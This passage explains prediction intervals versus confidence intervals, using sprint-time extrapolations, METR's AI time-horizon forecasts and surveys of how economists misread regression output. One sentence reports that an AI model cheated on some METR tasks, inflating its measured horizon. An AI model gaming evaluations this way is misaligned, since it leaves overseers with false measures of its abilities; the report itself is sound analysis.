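Regression software usually treats the inputs a user enters as exact, so the interval it prints leaves out these terms. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, notes that intervals are especially likely to be too narrow for models that forecast an outcome from assumed drivers. According to Chatfield, the need to forecast inputs partly explains why models with several variables often forecast no better than models that use only the outcome's own past. An input can greatly improve the fit and still be of little use for forecasting if nobody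 can predict it.

### The 2156 Olympics

A well-known extrapolation of sprint times has several of these problems. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (*Nature*, 2004), Tatem, Guerra and colleagues used about a century of results to fit one straight line to the men's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and another to the women's. The lines accounted for 88% of the variance in the men's times and 79% in the women's.

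The women's line falls faster than the men's, and the two cross just before the 2156 Games, when the women's winning time would be 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. Tatem and colleagues' 95% interval for the crossing runs from the 2064 Games to the 2788 Games. They also tried more complicated curves and found no significant improvement over straight lines. As with the ten years, this is weak evidence that the lines stay straight, because a bend too small to detect in the data can greatly change a prediction for a century later.

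For the next Games, in 2008, they forecast 9.73 ± 0.144 seconds for men and 10.57 ± 0.232 for women. These ranges are much narrower than 95% prediction intervals, which would be about ± 0.30 and ± 0.49. Refitting the lines to the winning times up to 2004 gives prediction standard errors of about 0.145 and 0.232, so each range extends only one standard error either side of the forecast and should contain about two-thirds of outcomes.

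*2024 Olympic Games Statistics* (Nakamura, 2024) lists the men's winning times up to the 2021 Tokyo Games, and *Olympics 100m champions* (Purohit) gives the winning time for Paris in 2024.

| Games | Men's line (seconds) | Men's winning time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.73 | 9.69 | −0.04 |
| 2012 | 9.69 | 9.63 | −0.06 |
| 2016 | 9.64 | 9.81 | +0.17 |
| 2021 | 9.59 | 9.80 | +0.21 |
| 2024 | 9.55 | 9.79 | +0.24 |

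Usain Bolt won the first three of these races, and his times in 2008 and 2012 were slightly faster than the line. Since then the men's times have barely changed while the line has kept falling.

The women's line has done worse. The women's winning times in 2008, 2012 and 2016 were all well above it, according to *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a Calling Bullshit case study. The winning time in 2021 was 10.61 seconds, but the line gives 10.35. In 2024 it was 10.72, according to ESPN's *Who are the world's fastest humans?*, but the line gives 10.30. The lines predicted a gap of 0.75 seconds between the men's and women's champions in 2024, but it was 0.93.

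Even so, all of these results are inside their 95% prediction intervals. For the women in 2024, the interval is about ± 0.52 and the miss is 0.42. A forecaster who checked only the intervals would find nothing wrong after five Games. But all five women's times are on the same side of the line, which is more worrying. This is weaker evidence than five independent misses would be, because all five forecasts come from the same fitted line.

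The distant forecast is much more sensitive to new data. When Calling Bullshit refitted the lines after the first three of these Games, the crossing moved by more than eighty years. Three new results for each line were enough because a small change in the difference between the slopes moves the crossing a long way.

Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, replied to the paper by extending its lines until they gave a winning time below zero, in about 2636. The 95% interval has the same problem, though it looks more cautious than the single date. Its upper end is 2788, when the men's fitted line gives a winning time of 1.1 seconds. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the slopes and intercepts, but not for the possibility that times will level off.

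The lines also fail when extended backward. Calling Bullshit extended them to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC and got an implausibly slow winning time of about 40 seconds.

Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, argues that a single race every four years is a poor basis for such a forecast when world records and many other competitions are available. Averaged over the Olympic running events, the gap between men's and women's world records was 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024. At-a-Lanta's *Progression in Athletics?* averages the ten best results in each year, which reduces the noise enough to show a bend in the women's 100 metres, while the men's is close to a straight line.

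Rohrer also points out that the answer depends on the choice of units. In an earlier forecast, from 1992, Whipp and Ward assumed that running speed rises in a straight line, whereas Tatem and colleagues assumed that finishing time falls in a straight line. The two assumptions can't both be true, because time is distance divided by speed.

It is hard to tell from a century of data whether time or speed follows a straight line more closely. If a straight line for speed agrees with the men's line for time in 1908 and 2008, the two never differ by much more than 0.03 seconds between those years, far less than the scatter of winning times. By 2156 the line for speed gives 8.46 seconds instead of 8.10, and it never gives a time of zero. The standard error from fitting either line doesn't account for the possibility that the other is closer.

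The forecast makes the same statistical mistake whether or not Tatem and colleagues meant it seriously, which is unclear. Calling Bullshit suggests it was a tongue-in-cheek comment on extrapolation, and Tatem acknowledged in HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* (2004) that it was a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Rohrer treats it as an example of researcher bias.

### How often real intervals contain the outcome

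The direct way to check a forecasting method is to hide the latest data, build prediction intervals from the rest and count how many contain the hidden outcomes. Hyndman and colleagues did this in a 2002 paper using exponential smoothing models, a common family of methods that give recent observations more weight than older ones. According to Hyndsight, their 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes.

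These 95% intervals missed between 13% and 29% of the time instead of 5%. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, their true standard deviation would have to be about 1.3 to 1.9 times the stated one to produce those rates. The figures don't transfer directly to a fitted straight line, because intervals from exponential smoothing usually leave out the error in the estimated parameters, while the regression formula includes it. For the ten years of data, that error makes up 54% of the squared prediction standard error at year 15.

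The prediction standard error from a linear fit accounts only for the noise and the error in the estimated parameters. Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists three other sources of forecast error: the choice of how many terms the model has, the chance that the model was wrong for the past, and the chance that it will stop being right.

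Chatfield reviewed the evidence that intervals are too narrow and gave five possible reasons, not all of which apply in every case:

- The errors may not be normal, for example because of occasional outliers or mistakes in the data.
- The forecaster may have to forecast the inputs too.
- The forecaster may have chosen the wrong model.
- The parameters are estimates, even when the model is right.
- The model may change, either gradually or suddenly, as many economic relationships did after the 1973 oil crisis.

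Chatfield thought that error in the parameters usually matters less than choosing the wrong model, except in short series. One problem is that forecasters often use the same data to choose a model and to fit it. If they try many models and keep the one with the smallest residuals, s will be too small because some models fit well by luck, and the formula does not correct for this.

Chatfield describes a case in which researchers fitted neural networks to a standard series of airline passenger numbers. The standard deviation of the errors in predicting new data one step ahead was typically about twice that of the errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the old data better but predicted the new data worse.

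Forecasts of the oil price give an idea of how much the choice of model can add to the standard error. David Draper examined ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price in 1990. Their forecasts often differed greatly, and Chatfield reports that none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is the only part that forecasters normally report. On that estimate, the standard error should have been √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the one normally reported.

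## Forecasting when a trend will reach a threshold

Planners often want a date instead of a value, such as the year in which demand will exceed a power station's capacity. The line fitted to the ten years of data, 10 + 2x, reaches 50 at x = 20. The 95% range is 18.3 to 22.1 for the date when the true line reaches 50, and 18.0 to 22.5 for the date of a single observation equal to 50.

### Turning the interval into a range of dates

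Fieller's method includes every x at which the confidence interval for the line contains the threshold, which here is 50. At year 18 the interval is 46 ± 3.26. Its upper limit is 49.26, so the method excludes year 18. At year 19 the interval is 48 ± 3.50, which contains 50, so the method includes year 19.

There is no need to try the dates one by one. The method keeps every x for which

(10 + 2x − 50)² ≤ 2.306² × [1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5]

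This is a quadratic in x, and the two sides are equal at 18.3 and 22.1.

Suppose the true line reaches 50 at some unknown date. The range contains that date if and only if the line's interval at that date contains 50. This happens in 95% of reruns, so the range has the right coverage.

For a single observation, we add 1 inside the bracket to account for the new observation's noise, and the range becomes 18.0 to 22.5. This is a 95% interval for the date of an observation of 50 whose date is missing. Laboratories routinely do the same kind of calculation, which they call calibration, when they use a fitted line to work back from an instrument's reading to the quantity that produced it.

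A common shortcut is to divide the standard error of the line at x = 20 by the slope. This gives 1.63/2 = 0.81 years, and a range of 20 ± 1.9, or 18.1 to 21.9. Here the shortcut is nearly right, but both limits are a little early.

### Why the range is lopsided and can have no end

The range for the true line extends 1.7 years before year 20 and 2.1 years after it. It starts when the upper limit of the line's interval reaches 50 and ends when the lower limit does. The range extends further after year 20 because the interval is wider at the later date.

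With a poorly known slope the effect is much larger. Suppose the fitted line stays at 10 + 2x but the residuals are several times bigger:

| Residual standard deviation | Standard error of the slope | 95% range for the true line reaching 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 18.3 to 22.1 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 15.0 to 35.1 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 13.5 to 66.5 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 12.9 to 136 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 12.4 onwards, with no upper limit |

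In the last row, the slope's 95% interval includes zero. A flat line would never reach 50, so the range of possible dates has no upper limit. (The method also includes all dates before about year −928, because a slightly falling line would have been at 50 in the distant past.) The shortcut gives 20 ± 15 for the same data, which looks ordinary but is badly wrong.

The forecast that women sprinters would overtake men in 2156 had an interval that stretched much further after that year than before it, for the same reason. Calculating the date means dividing by the difference between two slopes, which was small and uncertain.

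### The first observation above the threshold

Forecasting when sales will first exceed 50 is a different problem again, because a single observation can exceed 50 by chance before the true line gets there.

How early the first observation to reach the threshold comes depends on how often we observe. Suppose the true line is exactly 10 + 2x, with x in years, and σ = 1. With one observation a year, the line rises by two standard deviations between observations, so noise rarely pushes an observation to 50 before the line reaches it in year 20. The first observation of at least 50 comes in year 19 about 2% of the time, in year 20 about 49% and in year 21 about 48%.

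Now suppose there is an observation every month, with the same independent noise in each. The line rises by only a sixth of a standard deviation between observations, so many of them could exceed 50 while the line is still a little below it. On average, the first observation above 50 comes about five months before the line reaches 50, and it comes before the line does in 92% of reruns. By symmetry, the last observation below 50 comes about five months after the line reaches it.

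Fieller's method gives neither of these dates. A forecaster can simulate the first crossing by drawing many plausible lines and noise variances, adding noise to every future observation, and recording when each simulated series first passes the threshold.

### When AI will manage a month-long task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a well-known forecast of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from about a second to 30 hours. They ran 13 AI models released since 2019 on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as the time people need rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

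They then fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log(time horizon) = intercept + slope × release date

A constant slope on a log scale means a constant doubling time. The estimate is 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

The threshold was 167 hours, about a month of human work. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the calculation with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about eight doublings. At 218 days each, the threshold is reached 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029.

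The forecast date depends far more on the slope than on the level. If the true doubling time were twice as long as estimated, the date would be 4.8 years later. If every horizon were half as long as measured, the date would be only 0.6 years later, the time needed for one extra doubling. Their 80% interval for the date runs from late 2028 to early 2031.

### What METR's intervals include

Kwa and colleagues computed the interval for the doubling time with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new data sets at random from the existing data. They redrew the groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within them, then the individual attempts, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the doubling time depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

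The horizon estimated for any single model is very uncertain. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But a harder set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together, which mostly shifts the line down and changes its slope little. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon.

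Redrawing the tasks leaves the same 13 models in every bootstrap sample, so the range of 171 to 249 days covers errors in measuring their horizons but not the real differences between models released at the same time. For the forecast date, Kwa and colleagues also redrew the models, varied some choices in the fitting and added random errors to the human times.

In both cases, the interval reflects uncertainty in the fitted line. Each bootstrap sample produces a new trend, and the date is when that trend reaches 167 hours. The bootstrap does not add the scatter of a future model around the trend. But Kwa and colleagues say the interval is for when a model able to do month-long software tasks will come out, which sounds more like the date when a model first reaches the threshold. With a doubling time of 212 days, a model whose horizon is 50% above the trend reaches 167 hours about four months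 before the trend does.

Some errors in the horizons are also outside the task bootstrap. In March 2026, METR examined them for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours:

- Reasonable alternatives to the success curve lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Noise in the human times might have inflated the longest horizons by enough that correcting it would cut them by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was possible.
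- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of its high scores on a handful of them.

The doubling time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time.

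None of these checks shows whether the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the growth rate and from differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which the interval accounts for.

### Four curves through the same data

A 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data up to December 2025 fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. On the ability scale it used, a straight line means a constant doubling time. The four shapes fitted about equally well, with almost identical average squared errors in predicting success and a gap of only about six points between the best and the worst on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

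Their forecasts differed widely. The quadratic and the power law bent upwards and reached the month-long threshold sooner than the straight line, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it. Adding the older models, back to 2019, didn't settle which curve to use. We had the same problem with the quadratic fitted to the ten years, but here the choice of curve can determine whether there is a date to forecast.

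METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that constant doubling fitted the 2019 to 2025 horizons much better than a steady increase in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but the early part of a levelling-off curve looks like constant doubling, so the data can't rule out a ceiling.

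Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

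The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the straight line on the log scale is a real finding about the past. But if multiplying the horizon by a given factor is not equally hard at every length, we have less reason to expect the next few such increases to take equal time.

### A forecast from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Each AI model gets a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the percentage the model is expected to get right. The paper fits the scale to 1,324 results from 179 models. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 2.65.

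The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line by three years gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make that number meaningful, Ho and colleagues converted it to METR's time horizon, using a second fitted line between the capability score and the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

Their forecast was a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

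The published interval is for the line, not the next model, because changing only the slope reproduces both of its ends. GPT-5's score is 2.65, and three years of growth at 0.45 a year, the lower end of the interval for the slope, raises it to 4.00. The formula converts that score to about 440 hours, or 2.6 weeks of 168 hours. Growth at 0.67 a year gives a score of 4.66 and 29.9 weeks.

So the interval includes only the uncertainty in the slope. It treats GPT-5's score as an exact starting point and the conversion formula as exact, even though the formula comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most. It also doesn't allow for how far a particular model in October 2028 might be from the trend.

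The central figure of 17 weeks is harder to explain. Growth at 0.55 gives 7.9 weeks by the same calculation. A score of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

We can also turn this forecast into a date. At 0.55 units a year, the best score rises from 2.65 to 4.30 in 3.0 years. At the two ends of the slope's interval, the rise takes 2.5 or 3.7 years, which gives a range from spring 2028 to the middle of 2029. The range again extends further on the late side.

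The slope may have changed partway through the data. Ho and colleagues also fitted two joined lines and found a slope of 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. The later slope is just outside the 95% interval for the single line's slope. This isn't conclusive, since their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated data sets that had none. But a forecaster in late 2025 had to choose between 0.55 and 0.69, and the 95% interval doesn't account for uncertainty about that choice.

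### Record-setting models are a selected sample

Ho and colleagues fitted their trend only to models that set a new record when they came out. That makes sense for forecasting a threshold, because the first model to pass it will normally set a record. But the line then describes the trend among record-setting models only, and the residuals measure how far those models scatter around it.

Suppose the scores of models released in one year are normally distributed around that year's average with standard deviation τ. The expected best score is 1.54τ above the average among ten models and 2.51τ above it among a hundred. If the number of releases grew from ten a year to a hundred, record scores would rise by almost one standard deviation even if the average stayed the same. Part of a trend in records can therefore come from more companies releasing models.

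The best of ten also varies less from year to year than a single model does, with a standard deviation of 0.59τ. Residuals around a line through the records are therefore too small to give a prediction interval for the next model that any company releases. That model will also tend to fall below the line, because most models don't set records.

The residuals are also not independent, since each record has to beat the last. If scores contain measurement error, record-setters are more likely than other models to have been lucky in the measurement. Such luck matters less for METR's horizons than one might think, because the models all attempt much the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their horizons.

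METR's series may miss the first model to cross a threshold. METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases, so it warns on its page that the series is not a complete record of the most capable models.

### How the forecasts have done

Horizons grew faster than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about 14 months after o1, and we can compare its horizon with two extrapolations from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. One uses the long-run doubling time, and the other uses the doubling time of 104 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024 alone.

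| Source of the figure | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 218 days | 2.5 hours |
| Doubling every 104 days | 11 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |

The shorter trend did much better, although Kwa and colleagues had far less confidence in their recent trend because it rested on only six models. Their caution was reasonable, since a slope from six points over a short period has a large standard error, but the long-run slope was precise about a growth rate that no longer applied. (METR had also enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is not exact.)

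The change is still easy to miss in a long-run average. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with the larger set of tasks and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same update, estimated the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were too cautious. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

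The month-long threshold is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. The trend would reach it in early 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, or in about March 2027 if each takes 104 days. Both dates are before the original 80% interval.

It is hard to say whether the threshold has already been crossed. METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours, and from May 2026 its page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June, also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Only the last figure is past the threshold, and METR considered none of them robust.

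In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgment. For instance, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

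The trend of 0.55 units a year also looks too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate was the 0.69 units a year that Ho and colleagues found after their break, even the low end of that interval gives 0.90 units a year, well above the upper limit of 0.67. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

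Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons themselves are misleading. Naam compared horizons converted from capability scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

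This is partly a disagreement about which tasks to count, and Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If the factor of 133 stayed constant, it would shift the line down by about seven doublings. At 104 days per doubling, real work would then reach any threshold about two years later than the benchmark, and at 196 days, almost four years later. Naam argues that the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

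## How readers mistake one interval for the other

The AI forecasts in the last section came with intervals for the trend, but many readers will want to know how capable the next model will be. Researchers have found that many people, including economists who use regression in their own work, don't notice the difference between uncertainty about a trend and uncertainty about a single new observation.

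### A survey of 257 economists

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, first surveyed 111 articles that used linear regression in four leading economics journals. The usual table lists the coefficients and their standard errors. Only 10 of the articles gave the residual standard deviation, and 42 had a scatter plot. A reader can also calculate the residual standard deviation from the standard deviation of the outcome and R², the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted line accounts for, but 45 articles left out at least one of these.

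One survey study asked academic economists to draw conclusions about single outcomes from a fitted line. Each economist saw a fit to 1,000 artificial observations linking an input X to a payoff Y, and was told to treat the model as a very good approximation of reality. In half of the surveys, the fitted line was 0.32 + 1.001X and R² was 0.50. In the other half, the line was almost the same, but the noise was much larger and R² was 0.25.

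Within each half, Soyer and Hogarth presented the fit in three ways, which makes six conditions:

- **Statistics alone:** the coefficients with their standard errors, R², and the means and standard deviations of X and Y.
- **Statistics with a graph:** the same figures, a scatter plot and the residual standard deviation.
- **Graph alone:** only the scatter plot.

Everyone answered four questions. For the fit with an R² of 0.50, the questions and correct answers were:

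1. How large must X be to give a 95% chance of a positive payoff? (47)
2. How large must X be to give a 95% chance of a higher payoff than someone with X = 0? (67)
3. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.936 to 1.067. If X = 1, what is the chance of a payoff above 0.936? (51%)
4. If X = 1, what is the chance of a payoff above 1.001, the estimated slope? (50%)

The line leaves half of the payoff's variance unexplained, so the standard deviation of the noise is 40.78 × √0.5, or about 29. A normally distributed payoff has a 95% chance of being positive if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 47.7 here. The line reaches that height at about X = 47, which is the first answer.

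The second question compares two people, each with independent noise. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 29 = 41, so X has to be 67. With an R² of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 51, and the first two answers become 82 and 116, while the other two hardly change.

The table gives the percentage of economists who made the typical mistake on each of the first three questions.

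| Mistake | R² | Statistics alone | Statistics with a graph | Graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: an X below 10 is enough | 0.50 | 72% | 61% | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 67% | 41% | 7% |
| Question 2: an X below 10 is enough | 0.50 | 68% | 67% | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 70% | 47% | 15% |
| Question 3: the chance is above 80% | 0.50 | 60% | 63% | 9% |
| | 0.25 | 63% | 49% | 7% |

Adding the graph and the residual standard deviation made little difference when R² was 0.50 and helped somewhat when it was 0.25. The economists who had only the graph gave much better answers than the other groups, although they complained that they lacked the information to answer and were just guessing. They also finished in about 6 minutes on average, compared with about 11 for those who had only the statistics.

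### What the economists left out

Most of the economists who saw only the statistics ignored the new-observation term, which here is the noise in one person's payoff. With 1,000 observations, this noise accounts for almost all of the prediction standard error. At X = 47, the standard error of the line is 0.9 and the prediction standard error is 29.

Soyer and Hogarth's own answers leave out the error in the fitted line. To check whether this matters, Samuels (2012), in *A closer look at "How economists get tripped up by statistics"*, simulated a similar data set, applied the full prediction formula and again got 47. A symmetric 95% interval gives 56 because it leaves only 2.5% below the lower limit instead of 5%, but the question asks only about payoffs below zero, so 47 is the right answer. Samuels also estimated the answer by eye, looking for the input beyond which hardly any points in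 the scatter plot were below zero, and got about 50.

Many economists thought that an X below 10 was enough to make a payoff safely positive. They may have looked for where the line is safely above zero instead of where a single payoff is. The line is safely above zero at an X of about 2.7, which a reader could easily mistake for the answer about payoffs. But a single payoff has only a 54% chance of being positive at X = 2.7, and a 64% chance even at X = 10.

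On the third question, most respondents apparently made a further mistake, treating the interval from 0.936 to 1.067, which is for the slope, as a range for the payoff at X = 1. The line's height there also depends on the intercept, so its 95% confidence interval is much wider, from about −2.3 to 5.0, and payoffs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 29. Lowering the threshold from 1.001 to 0.936 therefore adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that a payoff exceeds it, whereas most of the economists thought it turned an even chance into a near certainty.

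Between 84% and 93% of respondents in each condition got the fourth question right. Soyer and Hogarth reasonably take this as a sign that respondents were paying attention, but the question doesn't test whether they understood the noise. Someone who mistakes the slope's interval for a range of payoffs also answers 50%, because the estimated slope is in the middle of that interval.

The comparison between the two fits is better evidence. Reducing R² from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the correct answer to the first question from 47 to 82, but about the same proportion of economists shown only the statistics chose an X below 10 for both fits. They would have had to ignore the size of the noise to do that.

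Readers can make the same mistake with the ten years of data. The slope is 2 and its standard error is 0.11, so the slope is 18 standard errors above zero and the trend is almost certainly upward. A reader might wrongly conclude that the outcome is almost certain to rise from year 11 to year 12. The outcome in each year has its own noise, so the standard error of the predicted rise is 1.42. Even if all the assumptions hold, the outcome in year 12 has about a 10% chance of being lower than the one in year 11.

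### How far to trust the survey

Soyer and Hogarth sent 3,013 survey requests. About a quarter of the recipients opened the survey, and 9% completed it. Economists who were confident with statistics may have been more willing to finish, or they may have been too busy. Soyer and Hogarth say they don't know whether the sample was biased, or in which direction.

Dropping out is unlikely to explain the difference between the displays (72% versus 3%), because completion rates were much too similar. Of those who opened a survey with only a graph, 38% finished it, compared with 31% in the other conditions. However, only about 30 to 50 people answered each question, so the 72% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

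The economists received no payment. Soyer and Hogarth write that research on incentives suggests payment makes people try harder but does not necessarily make them more accurate on average. Respondents had no time limit and could use calculators and textbooks.

The questions were unfamiliar too, because economics articles rarely discuss the chance of a single outcome. This probably explains some of the errors, but it can't explain all of them, since the people with only a graph answered the same questions. The unfamiliarity is also part of the finding, because an economist who reads regression tables every week but never has to ask about one outcome gets little practice in adding the noise.

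In the four conditions with statistics, 35% of the economists answered accurately. Neither their rank nor how often they used regression made a clear difference, but their field did. The proportion was 51% among econometricians and 64% among those who worked in statistics, though the second group had only 11 people.

### What the commentators said

The final version of the paper, *The illusion of predictability* (2012), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* with several commentaries, including one by Ziliak (*Visualizing uncertainty*, 2012). Hogarth and Soyer (2012) replied to the commentaries. The final version proposed simulation tools that would let readers enter an input and see a range of possible outcomes instead of calculating it.

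In *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, Armstrong (2011) thought the survey revealed part of a larger problem. Around 1944, the economist Milton Friedman fitted a regression to the lifetimes of alloys for turbine blades. The regression had a high R² and statistically significant coefficients, and it predicted that two new alloys would last several hundred hours. In the laboratory, one broke after about two hours and the other after about three.

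Armstrong had once produced an equally impressive fit from random data. He started with 31 observations and 30 possible inputs, all taken from a book of random numbers. He used a standard procedure to select the inputs and dropped three outliers in the process. The final regression had eight inputs and an R² of 0.85 after adjustment for the number of inputs.

These are failures of the model, whereas Soyer and Hogarth had told their respondents that the model was right. Even a correctly calculated prediction interval would not have helped with Friedman's alloys. But Armstrong's remedy would help with both problems. He wanted software to report first how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to, and to put a warning label next to the button for the traditional statistics. In the survey's example, prediction errors on new data would have had a standard deviation of about 29, the figure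 that most respondents ignored. Ord complained in another commentary that few regression packages make such tests easy.

Armstrong also preferred confidence intervals to significance tests. He cited an experiment in which researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine interpreted a set of results. Of the 57 who thought in terms of confidence intervals, 95% reached the correct conclusion, compared with 40% of the 55 who relied on significance. Confidence intervals may well be better for judging whether an average effect exists, but later experiments with graphs found that they can badly mislead readers who are predicting a single outcome.

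### Paying too much for a boulder

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this with a game in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. Participants recruited online imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent. Whoever slid their boulder further would win 250 "Ice Dollars". Before the contest, participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. The standard deviation of individual slides was 15.3 metres for both boulders.

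The special boulder wins about 57% of the time. It raises the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, so it is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings.

Some participants saw the average distance for each boulder with a 95% confidence interval, based on 1,000 slides. These intervals extended only about 1 metre on each side, so there was a clear gap between the two boulders. Other participants saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended 30 metres on each side and overlapped almost completely. (With 1,000 slides, the error in the average adds practically nothing to a prediction interval, so Hofman and colleagues left it out.)

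The first experiment had 2,351 participants, of whom 1,743 passed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and expected to win 86% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time. Both groups were too optimistic, but prediction intervals reduced the error.

Hofman and colleagues also tried adding information to the caption about the kind of interval the picture didn't show. This narrowed the difference in average offers from 30 Ice Dollars to 18 and more than halved the effect on the estimated chance of winning. The remaining difference suggests that many people relied on the picture more than the caption.

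The distinction between averages and individuals applies to these results too, because the display had a large effect on the average reader but individual responses overlapped. The average offers differed by 30 Ice Dollars, or 0.57 standard deviations of individual offers. If the offers were roughly normal, a random participant who saw confidence intervals would offer more than a random participant who saw prediction intervals about 66% of the time. For the estimated chance of winning, the difference was 1.29 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 82%.

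A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after the attention check, added two displays. One showed the confidence intervals on the wider axis that the prediction intervals needed, which made them look tiny. The other was an animation of one random slide of each boulder at a time, at 2.5 frames a second. Participants also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they thought 100 slides would land, and the spread of the balls measured how much variation they expected.

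| Display | Average offer in Ice Dollars | Expected standard deviation of slides |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 m |
| Confidence intervals on a wider axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animated slides | 49 | about 17.5 m |
| Correct value | 17.5 | 15.3 m |

People in every group got the average distances about right, so the displays mainly affected how much variation they expected. On average, readers who saw confidence intervals allowed for some variation beyond the interval, but not enough. If they had taken the interval literally as the range of slides, they would have expected a standard deviation of only about half a metre.

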